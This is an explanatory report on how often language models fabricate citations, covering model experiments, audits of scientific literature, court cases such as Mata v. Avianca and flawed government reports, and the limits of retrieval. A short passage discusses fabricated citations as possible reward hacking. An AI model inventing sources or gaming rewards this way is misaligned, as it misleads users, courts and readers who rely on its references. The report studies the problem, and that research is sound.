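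The two ends of this range come from studies with different definitions of fabrication. In June 2025, Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on mental health. They called a citation fabricated if they could find no publication that closely matched both its title and authors, and 35 out of 176 (19.9%) met that definition. In July 2023, Chelli and colleagues asked Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, for clinical trials on shoulder injuries. They counted a paper as hallucinated if any two of the title, first author and year were wrong, so a real paper with two wrong details would count. By this measure, 91.4% of Bard's papers were hallucinated, compared with 28.6% of GPT-4's. The range also leaves out a lower figure from a paper that Zhao and colleagues cite. Walters and Wilder found in April 2023 that 18% of GPT-4's citations were fabricated, compared with 55%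 of GPT-3.5's.

The rate of fabricated citations varies widely by topic, even when the model and the definition of fabrication stay the same. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its citations on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied much less than depression. For binge eating disorder, the rate was 17% in a general review and 46% in one on digital treatments.

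This pattern fits the statistical account, since GPT-4o was presumably trained on far more text about depression than about body dysmorphia. Similarly, Niimi (2025) found that models cite a paper more accurately the more often other papers have cited it.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, compared ten models on 69,557 citations. Fabrication rates were lowest for research on AI and language processing (27%) and highest for structural engineering (50%), where fewer papers are free to read online. All ten models fabricated citations more often when he asked for "recent" works (74%) than for "seminal" ones (55%). He doesn't explain why both rates are well above the overall rate of 42%, so the direction of this effect is more reliable than its size.

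Naser's rates also differ widely by model, from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5-mini's rate was much lower than GPT-4o-mini's 45.3%, but Haiku 4.5's was higher than Haiku 3.5's 48.8%.

These figures depend heavily on how strictly Naser matched citations to databases. He scored the best match for each citation from 0 to 100 and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. With a threshold of 65, the range shrinks to between 9.3% and 23.8%. The looser threshold is probably more accurate. When another model searched the web for 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79, it judged 71 of them real. Citations in that score range make up 58% of those he first counted as hallucinated.

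Xu and colleagues report an even wider range for 13 models, from 14% to 95%. They compared only titles, so a citation with a real title and invented authors would pass their test.

In a control test, Naser asked about the same topics without requesting citations, and none of the 3,030 responses contained any. He concludes that the prompt causes the fabrication. That seems too strong, since a model that gives no citations can't fabricate one. The request explains why the model starts producing citations, but not why it gets them wrong.

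Repeating the request is a better way to spot fabricated citations. Naser could match 89% of citations to a real work when a model gave them in at least two of three attempts, but only 29% when it gave them once. Fabricated citations therefore tend to change from one attempt to the next, like the dates models give for Adam Kalai's birthday. By contrast, a model often misreads redefined everyday words in the same way every time.

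### Real works with the wrong details

Many reported "hallucinations" are citations to real works with one detail wrong. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he hadn't written, but only the author was wrong. A reader can usually still find the work despite such an error.

Headline figures often combine fabricated citations with inaccurate citations to real papers. Linardon and colleagues say in their abstract that nearly two-thirds of GPT-4o's citations were fabricated or inaccurate, but they counted 99 out of 176, or 56%, and only 35 of those were fabricated. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three models for papers on intensive care for brain injuries. They report a hallucination rate of 55%, but about half of the faulty citations were to real papers.

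The gap is widest in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), which examined 641 works that three AI systems had cited and human reviewers had not. This table separates the two kinds of error in that study and three others, beginning with Walters and Wilder's results for GPT-4:

| Models and task | No such work | Real work, wrong details | Correct |
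|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, short student papers, 2023 | 18% | 20% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, mental health reviews, 2025 | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, brain injury care, 2026 | 28% | 27% | 45% |
| ChatGPT and Gemini systems, physics reviews, mid-2025 | 3% | 64% | 33% |

Of the physics citations, 67% were wrong and 3% were fabricated. Gemini produced 21 of the 22 fabrications. ChatGPT Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports, produced none.

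### Models of 2026

Models from 2026 still fabricate many citations when they can't search. In a March 2026 test, Seifi and Seyfi turned search off and told the models not to make anything up. DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8% of its citations, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. Of the fabricated citations, 54% lacked an identifier, compared with 26% of the rest. GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 may therefore have had some internal sign that they were guessing, but they still filled in the other fields.

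*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 55.4% of the responses in its test, also without search, were fabricated. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, partly because it answered only about half the time. Only two of the 26 models ever declined to answer. A model can also get some parts of a citation right and others wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but named the right authors less than half as often.

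*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* finds that allowing models to abstain reduced fabrication for every type of question, including questions with no correct citation. Like penalties for wrong answers, permission to abstain changed the models' behavior without giving them a new link to any paper.

Training models with search tools may lead them to fabricate more citations when they work without those tools. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared 2025 and 2026 models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen on mathematics without internet access. The newer models cited far more works, so each response contained more fabricated citations, even where the share of fakes had not risen. The paper conjectures that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, and that without the tools the models keep citing but make up what they would have looked up. Nobody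 has tested this directly.

Outright invention is much rarer when models can search. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 papers and asked for complete bibliography entries. This is easier than suggesting papers, because the papers exist and two of the fields are largely filled in. The models invented only 1.8% of the details and left out 10.1%, but just 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. If errors in different details were independent, only about 23% of entries would have been entirely correct, so the errors cluster in particular entries.

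Models got 93% of the details right for highly cited papers and 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as a sign that models rely on memory even when they search. However, GPT-5 did much worse on AI papers from 2026 than on those from 2025, although both appeared after its knowledge cutoff. This suggests that models did worse on recent papers partly because search engines had not yet indexed the newest ones properly.

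Models that search the web can also invent addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested 53,090 web addresses from ten systems, most of them from 2025 or earlier. Between 5% and 18% of each system's addresses did not work. To separate invented addresses from pages that had gone offline, they looked for old copies in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. They found none for 3% to 13% of the addresses, which probably never existed, though the archive doesn't cover every page. This rate was 10.7% for agents that write long research reports and 4.8% for ordinary chatbots with search. Rao and colleagues suspect that the agents combine parts of addresses they have retrieved, much as a chimeric citation combines parts of real references.

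## How often do fabricated citations reach published papers, courts and official reports?

A model's fabricated citation is published only if neither the user nor anyone who checks the document beforehand looks up the cited work. Experiments on models therefore can't show how many fabrications reach readers. Researchers can measure this in scientific papers by searching millions of bibliographies, including those nobody has complained about, but the evidence from courts and official reports consists mainly of fabrications that somebody noticed.

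### Counting titles that match nothing

In one of the largest of these audits, Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million citations in 2.5 million papers from four collections:

- arXiv, the preprint site for mathematics, physics and computing (1.47 million papers)
- bioRxiv, a similar site for biology (262,000 papers)
- SSRN, which holds working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities (422,000 papers)
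- PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed journal articles, from which they took a random 10% of recent papers (375,000)

They looked for citations whose titles don't exist. Their software searched for the titles in an index built from two large catalogues of academic work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then removed entries that were probably not academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched. Cleaning up the titles and searching again reduced this to 1.54%. Finally, they looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

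The titles that still matched nothing included many real works that the catalogues had missed or the software had garbled. Until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, the share of such titles stayed fairly level. Zhao and colleagues treated that level as the method's ordinary error rate and counted only the later excess. They used a regression, but the idea is roughly

fabricated share ≈ unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models.

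For example, if 1.0% of citations matched nothing in 2021 and 1.4% match nothing now, the method estimates that 0.4% are fabricated, but it does not identify which ones.

Subtracting the earlier level corrects for the kind of false alarms that ruined İlter's first count, where they vastly outnumbered real fabrications. But it works only if the ordinary error rate has stayed the same. If authors began citing more obscure works, or catalogues became slower to list new works, the method would count the difference as fabrication.

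The link with AI writing makes such explanations less likely. Zhao and colleagues used the wording of arXiv abstracts to estimate how heavily authors had used language models. Papers with stronger signs of AI writing had more unmatched citations, and so did subfields where such signs were common. The correlation across subfields was 0.44, so estimated AI use accounts for about a fifth of the variation between them (0.44² ≈ 0.19). This is weak evidence on its own, but together with the timing it makes language models the most likely cause of the rise.

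### How many there are

For August 2025, the estimates were:

| Collection | Share of citations fabricated | About one in | Number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 256 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 476 | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 52 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 370 | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate of fabricated citations, but almost two-thirds of the month's total were in PubMed Central, because peer-reviewed journals publish so many articles. A citation in one of those articles is less likely to be fabricated than one in an arXiv preprint.

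Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year. An extrapolation can't be accurate to the last few digits, but the true number may well be higher. The four collections cover only part of the scientific literature, and the audit accepts a citation with a real title even if a model made up the authors. It also accepts a title that several papers cite, so a fabricated citation that spreads between papers can be counted as real.

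The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search tools and research agents, which gather citations automatically, may explain the delay. Models that can search invent far fewer works than models that can't, but the total could still have risen if many more people began to take citations from models. The audit's data stop in 2025, so they don't show how 2026 models have affected the total.

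### One or two in a long list

Zhao and colleagues found that unmatched citations were mostly spread in small numbers across many papers, with little sign that a few careless authors with entirely fictitious bibliographies accounted for the total. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched citations (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points over the study period, while the share in which at least half the citations were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. In PubMed Central, the increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points. Authors apparently take a list of mostly real works from a model and overlook one or two fabricated ones.

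The SSRN data partly fit the idea that a careless minority is responsible. The share of papers there with at least half their citations unmatched rose by 2 percentage points, while the share with a few unmatched citations rose by 7.4 points. İlter also found most of his thirteen fabricated citations in two papers, though he examined only 50 papers.

Fabricated citations are more common in papers by less experienced researchers. On arXiv, last authors on papers with fabricated citations had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than last authors on other papers from the same field and period. In PubMed Central, the gap was 27%. Rates were also higher among people working alone or in small teams. Newcomers know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice that a cited work doesn't exist, and small teams have fewer people who might notice.

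By 2025, these authors were publishing about as much as the comparison group. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that language models help inexperienced researchers produce more papers, including more inaccurate ones. Some of the catching up would probably have happened anyway, since new researchers usually publish more after three years.

### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators screen submissions, although they don't systematically check bibliographies. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the citations in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, several times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators had presumably rejected many of these manuscripts for other faults. But accepted papers greatly outnumber rejected ones, so an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated citations submitted to arXiv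 still appeared on the site.

Journals also rarely removed fabricated citations from the papers they published. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched citations to their published versions in PubMed Central, and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated citations remained. This covers only preprints that a journal eventually accepted. Reviewers may have stopped other papers with fabricated citations, so the estimate doesn't measure how many fabrications journals keep out.

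A journal's scientific impact was clearly related to its rate of fabricated citations only at the extremes. When Zhao and colleagues divided the journals into ten groups by impact, the lowest group had markedly more fabricated citations and the highest markedly fewer. Rates in the middle groups ranged from 0.11% to 0.24%, with no clear trend.

### Papers checked by hand

Smaller audits can confirm individual fabrications. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three leading computational linguistics conferences. The researchers first used software to flag citations that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's venues but had no close match in the catalogues. They then checked the flagged citations, which came from 2,950 papers, by hand. They counted a citation as fabricated if they could find no such work, or if the closest work differed in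 at least two important details, such as the title and the authors.

Twenty papers from 2024 (0.3%) and 275 from 2025 (2.6%) contained confirmed fabricated citations. The share was 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the last of the conferences. More than 100 of the 154 affected papers there were in the main programme or its companion volume, so the problem extended beyond small workshops.

The researchers confirmed a fabrication in one in ten of the papers that the software flagged. They did so in about 5% of papers with one flagged citation, 61% of those with four, and all of those with nine or more. An editor could check the papers with the most flagged citations first, but most papers with a confirmed fabrication had only one or two flagged citations and would be low on the list.

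In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) similarly audited research on teaching computing. From 113,588 citations in 5,225 papers published since 2021, they selected 464 for a detailed check and confirmed 30 fabrications in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. At the field's main annual conference, the number of confirmed fabrications rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Thirteen of the 30 citations matched no known work. The other 17 were chimeric citations, which paired a real title with at least some invented or wrongly credited authors. One attributes a real paper, "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", to David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox. The title, conference and DOI are correct, and all three men are prominent in the field, but none of them wrote the paper. A check of titles alone would miss all 17, so if other fields are similar,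 the audit by Zhao and colleagues could miss more than half of all fabricated citations.

Denny and colleagues also found that legitimate citations can easily look suspicious. Of 828 citations whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records, 229 were correct in the published PDF but garbled in the publisher's data file. Many others were acceptable variants, such as different ways of crediting a report by a committee.

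### Why the audits disagree

With İlter's survey papers, there are now four sets of figures:

| Audit | Papers | Share of citations fabricated | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| İlter | 50 surveys about language models, September 2025 to January 2026 | 0.14% | 8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | arXiv, August 2025 | 0.39% | – |
| Sakai and colleagues | Computational linguistics, 2025 | – | 2.6% |
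| Denny and colleagues | Computing education, 2021 to early 2026 | 0.03% | 0.3% |

Reported rates differ partly because some studies count citations and others count papers. İlter's audit found fabrications in 0.14% of citations but 8% of papers, because the survey papers in his sample have about 180 references each. Sakai and colleagues stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one fabrication, so they can give only the share of papers. Their 2.6% is therefore not comparable with Zhao and colleagues' 0.39%, which is a share of citations.

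The audits also differed in how thoroughly they searched. Denny and colleagues could not match 73,968 citations to the publisher's library, and they followed up only the 904 that appeared to cite a computing education venue. They would therefore have missed a fabricated psychology article. Their total also covers four years in which they found no fabricated citations. Of the 2026 main conference papers, 2.3% contained fabricated citations, close to the figure for computational linguistics.

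The studies also differ in their standard of proof. İlter, Sakai and Denny and their colleagues confirmed each case, so their counts are minimums. Zhao and colleagues estimate an excess, which includes fabrications that nobody has identified but could also include ordinary errors. A tenfold gap between such an estimate and a confirmed count is weak evidence that researchers in one field are more careless.

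The measured growth in fabricated citations is more reliable than any single estimate of how common they are, because each audit used the same procedure throughout. Audits by Zhao, Sakai, Denny and their respective colleagues all found a sharp rise. Denny and colleagues also cite an audit of biomedical papers by Topaz and colleagues, published in *The Lancet*, which found that fabricated citations increased substantially between 2023 and early 2026.

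### When the catalogue lists a work that doesn't exist

Google Scholar creates entries even for works it finds only in other papers' bibliographies, so a fabricated citation can get its own entry. Sakai and colleagues found one for "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly a 2024 conference paper by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang. No such paper exists, but at least two real papers cite it. Zhao and colleagues report that such entries have increased steeply since 2024.

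An author can therefore pass on a fabricated citation without using a language model. Sakai and colleagues describe a real paper whose entry in Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar lacks its first author, and an incorrect arXiv number that has spread to hundreds of citations. They argue against automatically punishing authors for a fabricated citation, because errors can come from these databases. An author who copied one from Google Scholar did at least consult a catalogue, but evidently didn't open the paper.

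This matters for anyone who hopes to fix fabrication by connecting a model to a database. A database entry is an explicit reference, but it helps only if the cited work exists. Zhao and colleagues add that developers often train models on the same open-access papers, so future models may learn today's fabricated citations as facts because they are repeated so often.

### From invented airline cases to *R v J*

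Lawyers cite earlier decisions to show what the law is, and a court can usually find out quickly whether a decision exists. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of court decisions that deal with AI fabrications. Its best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023.

The case was a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their legal database subscription gave them little access to federal decisions. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and *Martinez v. Delta Airlines*. Like many chimeric citations, these combine a real element, the airline, with an invented one, the dispute.

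Instead of withdrawing the citations when the airline's lawyers and the court questioned them, the lawyers stood by the cases and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written the copies too, and they contained more false citations. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, mainly because of what they did after the citations were questioned.

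Similar cases preceded *Mata*. In April 2023, Brazil's highest electoral court fined a lawyer over a filing he had written partly with ChatGPT. In May, an appeal court in Western Australia found that a man representing himself had cited authorities that didn't exist, though it could only suggest that AI was responsible.

English judges have also dealt with false citations of unknown origin. In *Ayinde*, a 2025 case against a London council, the claimant's lawyers cited five fictitious decisions and dismissed them as "minor citation errors". According to New Law Journal (2025), Mr Justice Ritchie could not conclude that AI had produced them, but he ordered the lawyers to pay costs and referred them to their regulators. In May 2025, a more senior court, the Divisional Court, heard the case together with another under its power to enforce lawyers' duties to the court (*Ayinde, R (on the application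 of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, 2025).

By 2026, fabricated citations had appeared in documents from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales. In an extradition appeal, a CPS document cited two non-existent decisions, and a junior barrister repeated them in a second document. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that nobody noticed them when the court considered whether to let the appeal proceed. The junior barrister later raised questions internally, shortly before the other side did. A further document filed in February no longer relied on the two decisions, without explanation.

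The CPS told the court that AI had probably produced the citations, but that the "operative cause was human error", according to Legal Cheek (2026). Senior managers reviewed 78 other cases by the same lawyer and found no similar problems, according to Legal Futures. The judge accepted the apology because the errors were discovered before the hearing and had not affected the outcome.

*CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) describes a second case, reported in November. A boy was challenging the decision to continue prosecuting him for an alleged rape. A senior prosecutor's written record of that decision referred three times to a 2024 case, *R v J*, which everyone agreed in court did not exist. The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a 2009 House of Lords decision. The boy's lawyers replied that *R v JTB* did not contain the principles she had attributed to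 *R v J*.

The judges called this "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference, because none of the principles in the record was wrong in law, and they dismissed the boy's challenge. They did not say how *R v J* had got into the record. A model could have made it up, or a person could have misremembered the name and date of a real case, so this is not a proven AI fabrication.

The prosecutor said she had written one name while meaning another case. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that only a speaker with intentions can make that kind of mistake. The court did not have to decide what "*R v J*" referred to, because it could test the legal principles without the name.

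### What the court database counts

Charlotin started his database of hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025, after noticing how little data there was on them. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 cases from dozens of countries in late November 2026, up from 979 in January. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British tracker, which includes suspected as well as confirmed cases, reached 100 in October.

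Most of the people involved were representing themselves. In October 2026, the software vendor Vaquill downloaded the database and counted 1,492 US cases. Lawyers were involved in 587 of them (39%), and about 20 involved neither lawyers nor people representing themselves, which leaves roughly 885 (59%) with self-represented people. The split was similar in the 50 most recent entries in a version from January 2026, which came from several countries and involved 30 self-represented people, 18 lawyers, one prosecutor and one judge.

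These figures don't show whether people without lawyers are more likely to submit fabricated citations, because nobody knows how many of them used AI or how many documents they filed. They do suggest that expertise offers limited protection. The number of American cases involving lawyers has also grown quickly. A researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) found 114 in the database in 2025, and a federal appeals court put the number at 239 in February 2026. The three counts may define a lawyer's case slightly differently.

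The fabrications that lawyers and self-represented people submitted usually came from chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Specialised legal research tools also make errors, at rates of 17% to 33% in one set of tests cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

The database can't be used to calculate a rate of fabrication comparable to those for scientific papers. It includes only decisions in which a court discussed the problem, so it misses false citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew after an opponent pointed them out privately. It also has no denominator, because no one has checked a random sample of the millions of filings that courts around the world receive each year. A rise in entries could mean that lawyers are submitting more fabrications or that judges are looking for them more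 carefully.

AI use is often inferred too. Charlotin normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material, but he makes some exceptions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Of the 50 entries from January, 42 list the AI tool as "implied", and only two name a tool. In one of the 50, a Kansas case, Charlotin's own checking software had found fabrications in the filing, but the court had not established whether it contained any.

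A few entries are outright errors. The Stanford researcher discarded three of the 117 American cases originally selected, two because the people involved were not lawyers and one because it was a duplicate. The January entries also seem to include one Maryland case twice, under slightly different names. So few errors hardly affect the total, but they show that someone has to read each decision.

### Are court cases becoming rarer?

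The number of cases seems to have fallen during 2026. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools for most of the decline.

The decline may be smaller than it looks, because decisions take time to enter the database. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390 cases for 2026, which leaves 944 from earlier years. Adding the first quarter's cases to those 944 gives about 1,406 by the end of March. Yet on 17 May, about halfway through a quarter that would eventually have 435 cases, the database contained only 1,455. Many of the spring decisions must have been added weeks or months later, and the same will probably happen with the autumn ones.

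Even if the decline is real, better models are only one possible reason. Lawyers may have become more careful after seeing others fined, or opponents may catch more fabrications before a judge has to write about them. Models may also be producing subtler errors that courts are slower to recognise, such as a false quotation from a real case. Of the 50 January entries, 47 involved at least one fabricated authority, and the other three involved only false quotations or misrepresentations of real material. That could mean subtle errors are rare, or that they are hard to spot.

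Charlotin thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered". In Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford calls the problem a widespread nuisance that is "metastasizing in size". The two views are compatible because a few thousand cases are a tiny share of the world's litigation, but each one takes up the time of a judge and an opponent, who must search for decisions that don't exist.

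### Reports for governments

No one has audited official reports as systematically as scientific papers, so the evidence consists of individual scandals. Two from 2025 are well documented.

In May 2025, a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on the health of American children, known as the MAHA report. The news site NOTUS checked its more than 500 citations and found seven works that appeared not to exist. The report credited the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes with a paper on adolescent anxiety that she said she had not written. The White House described the errors as "formatting issues", and the government replaced the false citations. Some of the web addresses in the report contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds, which suggests that someone had used ChatGPT, though the government did not say so.

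The second case involved the consultancy Deloitte, which the Australian government had paid about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, read the published report and noticed that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He found other works that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI language model. It also agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

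Officials and consultants defended both reports by saying that the errors did not affect the conclusions. The English judges reasoned similarly about *R v J*, but they had first examined the legal principles for themselves. A reader of a policy report usually can't make a similar check. A claim that rests on a nonexistent study may still be true, but the report has given no evidence for it.

### Who could have checked

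The three settings differ in who had a reason to look up a citation:

| Setting | Who used the AI tool | Who could have checked before anyone relied on it | Who usually found the fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Authors, often with little experience | Co-authors, moderators, reviewers and editors | Researchers auditing papers after publication |
| Courts | People representing themselves, lawyers and occasionally prosecutors or judges | Colleagues, the opposing side and the court | The opposing side or the court |
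| Official reports | Consultants and probably officials | Colleagues and the department that commissioned the report | Journalists and outside academics |

Opponents in court have the strongest incentive to check citations, because exposing a false one can help them win. They also need to read the cases cited against them to respond. Scientific reviewers gain nothing by finding a fabricated citation and rarely need to open every work in a bibliography. In the two official reports, the people who noticed the fabricated citations had no role in producing the reports, and one noticed only because he knew the supposed author's work.

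Zhao and colleagues argue that fabrications are easier to catch in science than almost anywhere else, because it has large catalogues and several layers of review, and that rates are probably higher in court filings and government reports. That is plausible for reports, whose sources range from academic papers to internal documents that no catalogue lists. It is less convincing for courts, which have searchable collections of decisions and, in most disputes, an opponent who wants to find mistakes. But people who represent themselves may not have affordable access to those collections, and the lawyers in *Mata* didn't either. The comparison is a guess, because nobody has measured the rate in either setting.

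In most of these cases, someone could have searched a catalogue or a collection of judgments and found within minutes that the cited work wasn't there. The model's lack of a link to such records helps to explain how it could fabricate a citation, but not why a lawyer then signed a filing containing it or why four out of five such citations got past arXiv's moderators. Those failures depended on whether people checked the records available to them.

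## Do search, supplied documents or images prevent these failures?

Many chatbots and research tools now search the web or a database before they answer, which should save lawyers and reviewers some checking. Search and the other remedies also test the idea that missing reference causes the errors, because each changes something different. Search and uploaded documents give a model more text. If someone asks for a person's birthday, that text only describes the person. But a court decision or research paper is itself a text, so a model that retrieves it has the citation's referent in its input. A catalogue lookup supplies an explicit reference, and training on images gives a model something closer to perception. Rewarding a model for saying that it lacks a document provides none of these and only makes it less likely to answer.

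If missing reference is the main cause of false answers, supplying a referent should remove most of them, and changing how willing the model is to answer should make little difference.

### From a question to a passage to an answer

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, describe how a tool with retrieval typically works:

1. Software converts the user's question into a vector.
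2. It searches a collection of documents for text with similar vectors, sometimes alongside an ordinary keyword search.
3. It filters the results and extracts the passages that seem most relevant.
4. It puts those passages in the model's input, together with the question.
5. The model writes an answer, still one token at a time.

Web search works very well for short factual questions. The reasoning version of GPT-5 answered 55% of SimpleQA's questions correctly from memory, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reached 95% with web search. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers may be wrong, so this left little room for improvement. Both the grounding account and the statistical one predict the gain from search.

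Retrieval can't guarantee a true answer because, in the last step, the model can still generate text that the retrieved passages don't support. The passages only make some tokens much more probable. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues note that models often add unsupported statements or contradict the passages, even when the passages are relevant.

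Search can also return the wrong passage. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge decided. The plaintiff was William Luther and the short ruling used the word "judge" nine times, so its text probably resembled the question. Retrieval made the error worse in one respect here, because it gave the user a link to a genuine document in answer to a question about a fictional judge.

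Similar wording is a particularly poor guide to relevance in law, because a ruling from the wrong state, or one that a higher court has since overturned, may use almost the same words as the ruling that applies. Even if the search finds the right exception to a general rule, the model may still follow the general rule because it learned from far more text about it. Sometimes the search misses the passage that matters, as when it finds a contract's clause about "Trademarks" but not the definition of that term.

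### Legal tools that promised no hallucinations

LexisNexis, which makes Lexis+ AI, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI and two tools from its rival Thomson Reuters between March and May 2024. They publicly registered their 202 questions beforehand so that they couldn't later choose the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams. Seventy concerned law that varies between courts or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts about a case, and 22 contained a false assumption.

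People with legal expertise marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. For example, an answer that correctly said the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage would still count as hallucinated if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning, instead of *Obergefell v. Hodges*. Refusals and answers that gave no source counted as incomplete.

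| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4, which had no documents to search, hallucinated more often than any of the tools. But when Magesh and colleagues looked only at the questions a tool had answered, the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. Part of their advantage therefore came from answering less often. Ask Practical Law AI searched only a library of articles by the company's own lawyers, which explains why it so often gave no answer.

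Many of the errors concerned real cases that were in the tools' databases. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. In another answer, it credited a court with a policy that the defendant, a games company, had announced. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from the case *Arturo D.* as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overturned it.

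Each of these citations had the right form and referred to a real decision that the user could open, but the answer misdescribed the decision. Law students who have sat in courtrooms also confuse a judge's ruling with a party's argument, and they can usually correct the mistake by reading the decision more carefully. The tool's mistake therefore need not arise because its word "court" isn't connected to any courts, as someone who blames missing grounding could argue.

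Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, so they had more places for an error and took longer to check.

The 17% and 33% figures are too old to be reliable error rates for legal tools in late 2026. Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4, and LexisNexis released a second version of its product soon after the test. The distinction between a false citation and an unsupported one is still useful.

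### A real source for an unsupported claim

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to measure that distinction in longer conversations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, medical guidelines and academic research, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite a source for each factual claim, except in programming. A third model then splits the answers into claims, finds and reads the cited sources, including PDF files, and checks whether each source exists as described and whether it supports the claim.

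In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced the SimpleQA test but said the test's questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires questions whose answers should not change over time. Checking the citation alone would not have caught this error.

With search turned on, the average share of hallucinated claims or programming answers fell from 60% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 54% to 38% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. For research questions, Fan and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure:

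| Model | Faulty source, no search | Faulty source, with search | Unsupported claim, no search | Unsupported claim, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28% | 6% | 74% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 7% | 84% | 30% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the faulty sources. It removed 65% of Opus's unsupported claims but only 30% of GPT-5.2's. Giving a model access to real records therefore largely solves the problem of citations to made-up sources. The remaining unsupported claims are mostly about papers that exist.

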